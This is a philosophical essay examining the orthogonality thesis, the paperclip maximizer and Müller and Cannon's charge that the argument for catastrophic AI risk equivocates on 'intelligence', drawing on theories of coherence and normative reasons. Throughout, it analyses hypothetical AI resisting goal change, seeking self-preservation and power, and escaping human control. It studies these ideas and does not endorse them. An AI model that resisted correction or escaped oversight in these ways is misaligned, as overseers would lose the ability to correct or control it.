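# Coherence, responsiveness to reasons and the definition of superintelligence

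## What is in dispute and the terms needed to judge it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which is far better able to achieve its goal than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence with this arbitrary goal and wrote that it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". In the story, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom meant this to illustrate a danger and did not predict that it would happen.

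The case also raises the question of whether intelligence includes the ability people use when they ask whether a goal is worth having. The machine plans better than any human alive, but it uses its planning ability to pursue something almost everyone regards as worthless. If intelligence includes the ability to question goals, the machine may not be superintelligent.

The answer bears on a well-known argument that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Its proponents hold that machines may come to surpass human intelligence and escape human control, and that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that the argument needs this last assumption. A tradition in ethics going back to Kant holds instead that greater rationality brings a better grasp of what is moral and a better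 ability to act on it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for catastrophic risk works only by using "intelligence" in two different senses.

The disagreement continues. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic, arguing that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the separation and uses a separate term, wisdom, for the questioning of goals. The disagreement seems to be partly about what very capable machines would do and partly about what to call them. Distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary.

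### Superintelligence, final goals and orthogonality

Bostrom has defined superintelligence more than once. In the 2003 paper it is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and Bostrom lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either: they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do many things worse than a single person does. (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

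The definition in dispute comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Müller and Cannon quote him, an intellect is superintelligent if it thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this definition tentative and left open how such an intellect might work and whether it would have conscious experiences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a stricter version in *Superintelligent*. In every cognitive domain, the machine must beat all humans by a significant margin or at least perform optimally. The option of performing optimally allows for games like tic-tac-toe, where a human can already play perfectly and no machine can do better.

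Under all of these definitions, whether a machine counts as superintelligent depends on how its performance in each domain compares with a human benchmark. The definitions do not specify whether judging which goals are worth pursuing is one of those domains. "General wisdom" in the 2003 list might seem to cover it, but the same paper gives the paperclip maximizer as an example of a possible superintelligence. Bostrom also wrote there that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that can be found by reasoning and evidence. He added that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. On this view, a machine could be good at answering moral questions without caring about the answers.

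A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with something else. Paperclips are the maximizer's final goal, while steel, electricity and factories are instrumental. For an office-supply company, paperclips are themselves instrumental, since the company makes them for money. If staplers became more profitable, the company would have no reason to keep making paperclips. The maximizer would switch from steel to a cheaper alloy, but it wouldn't switch from paperclips to staplers, however profitable they were, unless staplers somehow led to more paperclips later.

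The dispute centres on the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. A machine of low or high intelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating digits of pi forever, or making people happy.

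The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it is weaker than readers often assume. Someone could accept it and still expect every AI that people actually build to have decent goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they have in mind. The phrase "more or less" also allows exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have very complex motivations, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that the thesis is false if taken completely literally. He defends a restricted version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

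In stating the thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately makes no claim about rationality in any fuller sense, because some philosophers mean more by "rationality" than he wants to mean by "intelligence". Armstrong thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word, but he keeps "intelligence" because it is well established.

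A second thesis in the 2012 paper explains why a machine with a silly goal may not be harmless. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, such as continuing to exist, because an agent that no longer exists can usually do less to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

### Normative reasons and rational requirements

Anyone who says that the paperclip maximizer lacks something is criticizing it, and people criticize one another's thinking on at least two grounds.

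A woman intends to catch the 8:15 train and believes she will miss it unless she leaves the house now, but she does not intend to leave. Wanting to catch a train is fine, and staying at home may be too, but her attitudes do not fit together. She is breaking a rational requirement, a rule about which attitudes a person may combine. This one forbids intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary. The fault is the same whether or not the trip is a good idea, so an onlooker can spot it without knowing where she is going or why.

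Suppose a man bets his life savings on a horse. He knows the odds, wants the thrill more than the money, believes he has to get to the bookmaker by noon, and sets off in good time. His beliefs, wants and intentions may fit together perfectly, but most people would still call the bet irrational, because he will probably lose and have nothing left to live on. Philosophers call such facts normative reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of a belief, an intention or an action. Here, those considerations favour keeping the money. The word "normative" is needed because English also uses "reason" for a mere cause. Rust may be the reason a bridge fell down, but it does not count in favour of the bridge's falling.

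The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses the horse race and a case much like the train (a shopper who will not get on the bike) to distinguish two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality is having attitudes that cohere with one another, which the traveller lacks. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the normative reasons one has, which the gambler fails to do. Beliefs can also go wrong in either way. Someone who believes in astrology may have perfectly consistent beliefs despite having strong evidence against it.

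It takes more to fault the gambler than the traveller. The onlooker has to know something about the odds and the man's circumstances, and has to take a view on what matters in a life. Philosophers disagree about how far a person's reasons depend on what that person wants, so a determined gambler could reply that he does not care about a comfortable old age and therefore has no reason to save for one.

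The paperclip maximizer Bostrom describes wants paperclips, works out what it needs to get them and goes after it, so it is nothing like the traveller. It is much harder to say whether it is like the gambler. That depends on whether an agent that wants only paperclips has any reason not to fill the world with them and, if it does, whether failing to respond to that reason is a failure of intelligence or of something else.

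### Three standards for an agent

The dispute brings three standards into play, and a machine might do well by one and badly by another.

An agent is coherent if its beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, whatever they are about. Decision theorists mostly use a standard of this kind. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the choice of what to maximize as a personal preference that comes before the analysis. Some observers may find a preference unethical or lacking in common sense, but on this approach such objections fall outside decision theory.

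An agent responds to reasons when it believes, intends and does what its normative reasons support. By this standard, the content of a goal can count against the agent, as it does with the gambler.

Optimization power is the ability to steer the world into outcomes that rank high by some goal, whatever it is. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, builds on this to give a working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments. He then refines the definition by dividing optimization power by the resources the agent uses.

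Müller and Cannon state their objection mainly in terms of an agent's ability to reflect on its goals, and where they mention responsiveness to reasons, they draw on work about moral responsibility. Reading "reflection on goals" as response to normative reasons is therefore an interpretation. It is a natural one, but a person can reflect on goals without responding to normative reasons. Someone who reflects on two goals may only be checking whether they conflict, which is a question of coherence. A person may also reflect at length on whether a goal is worth pursuing and get the answer wrong.

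### What turns on the choice

Suppose that superintelligence, by definition, includes responding well to reasons, and that every agent, whatever it wants, has decisive reasons not to turn the planet into paperclips. Then the paperclip maximizer is not superintelligent, and a superintelligence with a monstrous goal is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. This conclusion requires both suppositions, and philosophers dispute both. If superintelligence is defined as optimization power alone, a superintelligence with a monstrous goal involves no contradiction.

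The choice of definition does not change how a machine behaves. Under the more demanding definition, a system with immense skill at planning and a final goal of making paperclips would not count as superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. Anyone arguing that we are safe from such systems needs a factual claim, that machines capable enough to be dangerous will respond to reasons. The less demanding definition does not establish a danger either, since people may never build a machine that they can conceive of.

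The choice of measure has recently become a practical matter too. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and enforcing such limits requires some measure. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. It indicates something about a model's ability, but it does not directly show whether the model's goals cohere or whether it responds to reasons, and prediction is not the same as steering the world towards a goal.

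### How to judge the dispute

Deciding between Bostrom's thesis and its critics takes several steps, and their order matters because an early mistake tends to look like a deep disagreement later.

1. Take the argument for catastrophe apart and find out what "intelligence" has to mean for each premise to be true. If one meaning serves throughout, the charge of using the word in two senses fails. If none does, the argument needs repair.
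2. Work out what coherence, response to reasons and optimization power each demand, and hold the paperclip maximizer to each of them separately. It is not much use to hear that the machine is or is not rational until one knows by which standard.
3. Ask whether optimization power brings response to reasons with it. An agent that can see the flaw in a plan and drop it might turn the same scrutiny on its final goal, or it might not. This is a question about how capable agents work, and no definition can answer it.
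4. Compare the claims with the AI systems that exist, bearing in mind that the argument is about machines well beyond them.
5. Describe the machine again without using the word "intelligent" at all, saying only what it can do, what it wants and how it would react to a reason against its goal. If the two sides still expect it to behave differently, they have a real disagreement. If they expect the same behaviour, they are arguing about a title.

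## Finding the sense of intelligence that each premise needs

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises and a conclusion.

1. The singularity claim: there is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, which would be out of human control.
2. The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. The conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

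The singularity claim condenses an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He wrote that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Müller and Cannon add that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself.

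Müller and Cannon's objection is unusual in that they think both premises are true on a charitable reading. They deny that the conclusion follows, and do not object that "intelligence" is undefined. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Müller and Cannon say that any reading of "intelligence" that makes both premises true makes the argument invalid.

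Strictly speaking, the three lines above also lack a link between the premises and the conclusion. Müller supplied one when the authors posted their paper for discussion on the forum LessWrong. Posting as VCM, he wrote that there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals. This version makes it clearer that a single system must have both features.

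### The charge of equivocation

Philosophers call it equivocation when an argument depends on using a word in different senses. For example, Maria keeps her savings in a bank, and a bank is a strip of land beside a river, but it doesn't follow that her savings are beside a river. Both premises are true, but they use "bank" in different senses.

Müller and Cannon base this on how writers on AI risk explain the word "intelligence". When discussing the singularity, these writers take human intelligence as the model, and a superintelligence has more of the same. Müller and Cannon read Bostrom's 2014 definition this way, which compares a machine with humans in virtually all domains of interest. When discussing orthogonality, Bostrom explains intelligence as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon find the same idea in the work of the computer scientists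 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who drew on more than 70 earlier definitions to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The idea is based on classical decision theory, which takes an agent's values as given. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller likewise calls the notion of intelligence used in AI instrumental.

In the lecture slides *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) describes general intelligence as problem-solving together with problem-defining. A chess player with instrumental intelligence looks for the best move, while one with general intelligence can also ask whether to try to win. An adult playing a small child, for example, may well decide to lose. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up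 a battle to win the war.

They then mark the two senses, with *g* for general and *i* for instrumental:

1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent-*g* AI, which would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence-*i* can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent-*g,i* AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Written this way, the argument is invalid because the singularity claim is about a machine that can reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis covers only the ability to achieve them.

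The quotations alone do not prove that anyone has equivocated. Bostrom's 2014 definition compares performance and leaves open how the machine achieves it. A machine might outperform people in every domain just by being extremely good at finding means to its ends, and then both premises could use the same sense of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon therefore need to show that neither sense works for both premises, and they try each in turn.

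### Using one sense in both premises

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the singularity claim can stand, but the orthogonality thesis becomes much bolder. It now implies that a machine could be superhumanly good at reflecting on goals and still want only paperclips. Müller and Cannon think such a machine might well revise its goal, as people sometimes do, and that the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible on this reading.

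"Intelligence" could mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. Some critics accept the orthogonality thesis in this sense, but not all do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That would count against the thesis even for purely instrumental intelligence, at least in creatures that evolved.

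Müller and Cannon doubt that an instrumental intelligence could get out of control. They point to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human and poses no threat to anyone. It has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and notice, for instance, that it needs electricity. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does this and works out that more computing power would help it win, and that it cannot win if it does not survive. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine able to consider its problem this broadly already seems to have general intelligence, so we should expect it to be able to reflect on its goals too.

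This reply conflates the ability to consider what bears on a goal with the ability to evaluate the goal itself. Omohundro's computer considers everything in the world that bears on winning at chess, but it never evaluates whether winning at chess matters. An illustration in Müller's own chapter suggests how much the first ability can grow without the second. A fly keeps bumping into a pane of glass, a cobra tries to get around it, and a cat remembers the obstacle from last time and takes another path. A chimpanzee might break the glass with a stone, and a human might find the key to the glass door. Each takes in more of the situation than the one before, and none has to reconsider whether to get past the glass.

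Müller and Cannon allow that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, from the strictly instrumental, through some widening of the problem, to unlimited consideration of goals. But they think it arbitrary to draw a line just before reflection on goals. If the line is not arbitrary, instrumental intelligence broad enough to take in the whole world suits both premises. In the forum discussion, VCM conceded that the paper had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined", which makes it harder to say how broad it can become before it stops being instrumental.

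### Whether general intelligence can contain instrumental intelligence

Perhaps general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, since generally intelligent agents are also good at finding means to their ends. This seems to offer an easy way out, because a machine that is superintelligent in the general sense would then also be superintelligent in the instrumental sense, and the orthogonality thesis would apply to it. Müller and Cannon reply in one sentence that the thesis would still hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's intelligence.

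A small model shows why they are right about the logic. Each possible agent has either low or high skill at achieving goals, and its goal is either paperclips or human welfare. Some agents can revise their goals and others cannot. An agent is generally superintelligent if it has high skill and can revise its goal. Now suppose that only the following agents are possible.

| | Cannot revise its goal | Can revise its goal |
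|---|---|---|
| Low skill | paperclips or human welfare | paperclips or human welfare |
| High skill | paperclips or human welfare | human welfare only |

In this model, the orthogonality thesis is true of skill, because for any level of skill and any goal there is a possible agent that has both. The singularity claim is also true if people are about to build a generally superintelligent agent and will be unable to control it. The conclusion can still be false, because the only agent of that kind wants human welfare.

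The difference lies in what each claim says exists:

- For every level of skill *s* and every goal *g*, there is a possible agent with skill *s* and goal *g*.
- For every level of skill *s* and every goal *g*, there is a possible agent with skill *s*, goal *g* and the ability to revise its goals.

The longer claim implies the shorter one, but not the other way round. For example, people of every age hold every political opinion, but it does not follow that Green Party members of every age do.

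Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out a related ambiguity in Bostrom's wording. The thesis could mean that more or less every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment (the strong version), or only that more or less every pairing is possible in at least one environment (the weak version). They describe situations in which an AI would give up its goal, which count against only the strong version. A defender of orthogonality therefore has to specify in which environments, and among which kinds of agent, the agent with the odd goal is supposed to exist.

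The model shows that the argument has a gap, but gives no reason to think that a highly skilled agent able to revise its goals could not want paperclips. That agent is missing only because the example leaves it out. An agent that can revise its goals may also keep them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, but adds that it might have no motive to change it. If Dung is right, the missing agent belongs in the table, and the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence too.

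The table includes another highly skilled agent that wants paperclips, and this one cannot revise its goal. If skill alone is enough to escape human control, the argument for catastrophe can be about that agent and need not involve general intelligence.

### Häggström's reply that instrumental intelligence is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, which is by definition the ability to achieve goals. A paperclip maximizer with enough of it could therefore fill the world with paperclips, outmanoeuvring anyone who tried to stop it.

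Häggström accepts Bostrom's 2014 definition and agrees that ethics is one of the domains of interest, so he thinks a superintelligence must be able to reason about ethics far better than humans do. The final goal of his hypothetical machine is still paperclips. His sense of "instrumental" is therefore much wider than the one Müller and Cannon had in mind when they discussed AlphaZero, and it is close to the broad instrumental sense that they think amounts to general intelligence.

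He also doubts that there is any other kind of intelligence. As he reads Müller and Cannon, they claim that general intelligence includes skills that are not instrumental, that these skills get in the way of the agent's goals, and that they would therefore stop the machine before it did any harm. Häggström rejects the first claim. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he thinks it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. He even describes a paperclip maximizer that, when threatened, abandons its goal because obeying will lead to more paperclips.

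This is less decisive than it sounds, because Müller and Cannon can agree that every mental skill may help with some goal. The ability to judge whether a goal is worthwhile, for example, is useful to anyone who wants worthwhile goals. They need an agent to be able to apply this ability to a goal it already has, without using that goal as the standard. Showing that the ability is useful does not rule this out. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in one of his arguments, which assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. He also allows that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and act on, though he is sceptical that there are.

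Häggström's defence of the argument requires only that a machine could be skilled enough, in enough areas, to escape human control while keeping a bad goal. It does not depend on the claim about all intelligence.

Dung agrees that the orthogonality thesis presupposes an instrumental understanding of intelligence, and describes Müller and Cannon's position more carefully than some of their critics do. Müller and Cannon think the thesis is false in the sense of "intelligence" that would make the argument for catastrophe valid, but they do not reject it outright.

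### AIXI as a test case

A LessWrong reader took the paper to mean that an agent whose intelligence is not confined to a narrow part of the world cannot have a stable narrow goal, because reasoning about the goal would destabilize it. The reader offered AIXI-tl as a straightforward counterexample.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates the weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can complete this calculation. AIXI-tl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it would still need far more computation than the universe allows. Neither agent can revise the reward it pursues. The reader called AIXI-tl "unambiguously superintelligent" and pointed out that its goal is perfectly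 stable.

Another commenter replied that AIXI is not evidence that an agent can reason about its goals and still keep them, because AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all. Müller added that the paper makes this point, and he and Cannon do say in it that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) helps explain why. AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges actions and observations with it, much as a person does with a video game. An agent in the real world is made of the same pieces as everything around it, which allows it to think about itself. AIXI's model of the world doesn't include AIXI, so it doesn't include AIXI's goal for AIXI to examine.

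The reply is right that nobody can learn from AIXI what happens when an agent examines its goal, but it also weakens Müller and Cannon's case against a purely instrumental reading. That case depends on the idea that an intelligence broad enough to be dangerous would be able to reflect on its goals. If AIXI is extremely capable across a huge range of environments and cannot reflect on its goals, then breadth does not guarantee the ability to reflect, at least in the mathematics. AIXI belongs in the same cell of the table as the highly skilled paperclip maximizer that cannot revise its goal.

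They could still answer that nothing like AIXI will exist, and that a machine people can build will be part of its world and able to think about itself. They could also question how capable AIXI is. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it has the maximum intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure. But without further assumptions about the universal Turing machine (the idealized computer used to define which hypotheses count as simple), we cannot show that AIXI succeeds at every task even within some restricted classes, such as repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payouts, so "unambiguously" was too strong.

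### Would be out of control, or could be

Another reader objected to the word "would" in the claim that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. This reader thought that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be. Müller, as VCM, confirmed that the paper had meant "definitely out of human control", but granted that perhaps the singularity argument does not require this, in which case it "has a different shape".

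The weaker wording makes the singularity claim easier to accept, and it suits the conclusion, since a risk is only a chance that something will go wrong. But it does not remove the equivocation. A tossed coin could land heads and could land tails, but it could not do both. Similarly, even if a machine with general intelligence could escape control and a machine with instrumental intelligence could want only paperclips, there might be no chance of a machine that did both.

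Probabilities make the missing piece easier to see:

P(escape and bad goal) = P(escape) × P(bad goal, given escape)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a superintelligence escapes control and, if it escapes, a 10 percent chance that it has a disastrous goal. The chance of both is 2 percent. The 10 percent must apply only to machines that have escaped. If only machines able to reflect on their goals can escape, and all of these give up disastrous goals, the figure is zero, however many other machines have disastrous goals. The orthogonality thesis does not supply this figure, because it is only about what is possible.

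Müller, again writing as VCM, seems to have had a repair like this in mind when he asked whether a valid argument might use a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence. The paper already grants that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this is perhaps a catastrophic risk, but it does not attribute that risk to superintelligence.

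More recent versions of the argument rely less on the two premises alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states orthogonality in explicitly instrumental terms, as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that an AI system will have any particular final goal. It then considers whether instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. Such an argument can use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout and so avoid the charge of equivocation, but it has to defend the claim that these agents would tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of that claim and finds that none establishes a strong enough version of it.

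### Bostrom's caveat about rationality

Nine years before Müller and Cannon's paper, Bostrom discussed an agent who reasons well about means but may still not be fully rational. In the example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would always choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side and says only that the man could have impeccable instrumental rationality and therefore great intelligence.

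Bostrom then extends the point to ethics. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is bound to be moved by them. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, he writes, if an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality "whilst lacking some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or lacking a faculty needed to fully understand the moral facts.

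This does concede the distinction. Müller and Cannon are right about which sense the orthogonality thesis uses, and Bostrom had said so himself.

The passage also partly answers their objection. Bostrom says he chose the instrumental sense because it is the most relevant one for working out what different systems would do. He warns against overlooking systems that are very powerful even though they fail to meet substantial normative standards. The singularity claim needs just such a system if "superintelligent" is meant in the instrumental sense. He seems to have meant to use one sense throughout.

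But he describes such a system as a possibility and does not show that anything could have so much influence while lacking the other faculty. Müller and Cannon doubt this. They grant for the sake of argument that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, but note that it would seem to need an understanding of agents, intentions and ethical reflection. To outwit people, a machine has to predict them, and people often act on their moral views. Predicting them may not take much moral understanding of its own, just as an atheist can predict when believers will go to church without sharing their faith.

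The caveat is harder to reconcile with the 2014 definition. If fully understanding the moral facts would move any agent to act on them, a machine that keeps making paperclips cannot fully understand them. It must fall short in ethics, a domain in which Häggström and the critics agree that a superintelligence should surpass humans. Whether Bostrom could still call it superintelligent would then depend on whether "virtually all domains" allows an exception for ethics.

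## Judging an agent by the coherence of its attitudes

The traveller who does not intend to leave for her train is incoherent whether or not her trip is a good idea. Similarly, a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income tax is legitimate contradicts himself. People of any politics can see this, though they will disagree about which belief he should give up. Someone with no opinion about paperclips can judge the paperclip maximizer's coherence in the same way.

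### Why philosophers separated coherence from reasons

In his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, Stephen Darwall made an influential case for treating coherence as a standard of its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of his examples, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo's thinking is flawed in a way that is separate from the wrongness of murder.

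Many philosophers at the time held that all of a person's reasons depend on that person's desires or ends. Jo seems to support them:

1. It is irrational for Jo not to intend to use the cleaver.
2. So Jo is failing to respond to a reason to use it.
3. So Jo's reasons depend on Jo's ends.

If this argument works, people can give themselves strong reasons to do monstrous things just by adopting monstrous ends. Darwall rejected the step from 1 to 2. The clash between Jo's attitudes is enough to explain why Jo is irrational, but it doesn't follow that anything counts in favour of using the cleaver.

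Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for the result Darwall wanted to avoid. John Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, objected on these grounds to the idea that intentions are reasons. If they were, merely deciding to do something could make it mandatory, even if nothing had justified it before. Beliefs raise the same problem. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. His beliefs conflict, but his delusion about being Superman gives him no good reason to think he can fly. Broome also pointed out that every proposition entails itself. If believing something gave people reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would justify itself.

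This kind of failing gets its current name from T. M. Scanlon's article *Structural Irrationality* (2007), but philosophers had already been discussing the idea under other names for decades.

The distinction between being coherent and having reasons matters for the paperclip maximizer. If having an end were enough to create a reason, engineers who gave a machine the goal of making paperclips would also give it a reason to pull down hospitals for their steel. If coherence is a separate standard, we can say that the machine would be incoherent if it believed it needed the steel but did not intend to take it, without saying that it has any reason to take it.

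### What coherence requires

Broome compares "rationality requires" with "the law requires". Rationality requires, for example, intending the means to one's ends. It does not require anyone to be alive, although being alive is necessary for being rational. The table lists five widely discussed requirements and a way for the paperclip maximizer to satisfy each. Credences are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

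| Requirement | What breaks it | How the maximizer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent beliefs | Believing something and also believing its opposite, or holding other beliefs that cannot all be true | Its beliefs about steel, factories and people do not contradict one another |
| Means-end coherence | Intending an end and believing that some means is necessary for it, but not intending the means | It intends to get whatever it believes it needs |
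| No akrasia | Believing that one ought, all things considered, to do something, but not intending to do it | It has no beliefs about what it ought to do, or believes only that it ought to make paperclips |
| Transitive preferences | Preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C | It ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and numbers never run in a circle |
| Probabilistic credences | Having credences that break the laws of probability, such as 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it won't | Its credences in any claim and in the opposite claim add up to 1 |

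Philosophers disagree about exactly what coherence requires. An author may believe every claim in her book and still write in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she seems rational. Broome explains in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that the means-end requirement must be limited to means that the agent believes will not come about unless she intends them. A woman may have to be awake at 6.00 to carry out her plans, but if she believes she will wake up then anyway, she doesn't need to intend to.

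The maximizer can pass all five tests because none of them restricts what a final goal can be about. The machine would pass in the same way if "human welfare" replaced "paperclips" throughout the last column.

The hardest test of a paperclip maximizer's coherence is akrasia, which is failing to intend what one believes one ought to do. Bostrom and Häggström both allow that a superintelligence could be better at ethics than any human. If the maximizer concludes that it ought, all things considered, to leave people alone, but doesn't intend to, it is akratic and therefore incoherent. It can avoid this if it believes only that morality forbids what it is doing, much as a driver can know the speed limit without believing that he ought to keep to it. Some philosophers would say that anyone who fully understood ethics must reach some conclusion about what they ought to do. If they are right, a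 coherent paperclip maximizer cannot fully understand ethics.

### Ava and the two ways of becoming coherent

An akratic agent can become coherent by changing either the intention or the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality is neutral between the two changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the dispute with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose she does not intend to do it. Let B stand for Ava's belief that she ought to do it, I for the intention to do it, and R for "rationality requires".

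- Narrow scope: B → R(I). If Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, then rationality requires her to intend to.
- Wide scope: R(B → I). Rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, she intends to.

Under the narrow-scope form, Ava is required to intend the killing because of her belief alone, and she can comply only by forming that intention. Under the wide-scope form, she can also comply by giving up the belief. Laws often have the wide-scope form. For example, if the law requires that anyone who drives has a licence, an unlicensed driver can comply by not driving.

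If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow-scope form implies that Ava ought to intend to kill everyone simply because she believes she ought to. This is bootstrapping again, and it is one reason Broome and others prefer the wide-scope form.

Defenders of the narrow-scope form reply that the two ways out are not equally good reasoning. A woman who decides to exercise because she believes she ought to is reasoning well, but she would be reasoning badly if she dropped the belief merely because she had no intention of exercising. In *State or process requirements?*, Niko Kolodny (2007) suspects that he and Broome have been discussing different things. Broome's requirements govern states, meaning the attitudes a person has, while Kolodny's govern processes, such as forming or dropping an attitude. Kolodny thinks that the debate over scope is sterile for states, but that some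 requirements on processes have narrow scope.

The wide-scope form does not remove every difficulty. Suppose Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief. Then she can become coherent only by forming the intention. If she ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the only means to what they ought to do, it seems she ought to form the intention after all.

A machine with an unchangeable goal is in a similar position. Suppose the maximizer believes that it needs the steel in a hospital but does not yet intend to take it. It could become coherent by forming that intention, giving up its goal, or ceasing to believe that it needs the steel. If it cannot change its goal and has excellent evidence that it needs the steel, only the first option is realistic, so becoming coherent would make the machine more likely to take the steel.

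### How incoherence can cost money

Suppose a collector prefers a clock to a lamp, a lamp to a vase, and a vase to a clock. She will pay a dollar to exchange any of these for one she prefers. She starts with the vase and 30 dollars.

1. She pays 1 dollar to exchange the vase for the lamp, and has 29 dollars left.
2. She pays 1 dollar to exchange the lamp for the clock, and has 28 dollars left.
3. She pays 1 dollar to exchange the clock for the vase, and has 27 dollars left.

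She now has the vase she started with and is 3 dollars poorer. After ten rounds she has the vase and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Nobody can lead the paperclip maximizer through a series of paid exchanges that leaves it expecting fewer paperclips than when it started. It pays for an exchange only if it expects more paperclips as a result, even after the cost, so its expected number of paperclips rises with every exchange.

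A Dutch book is a similar trap for credences. Suppose someone's credence is 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it won't. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 41 cents as a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.01 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

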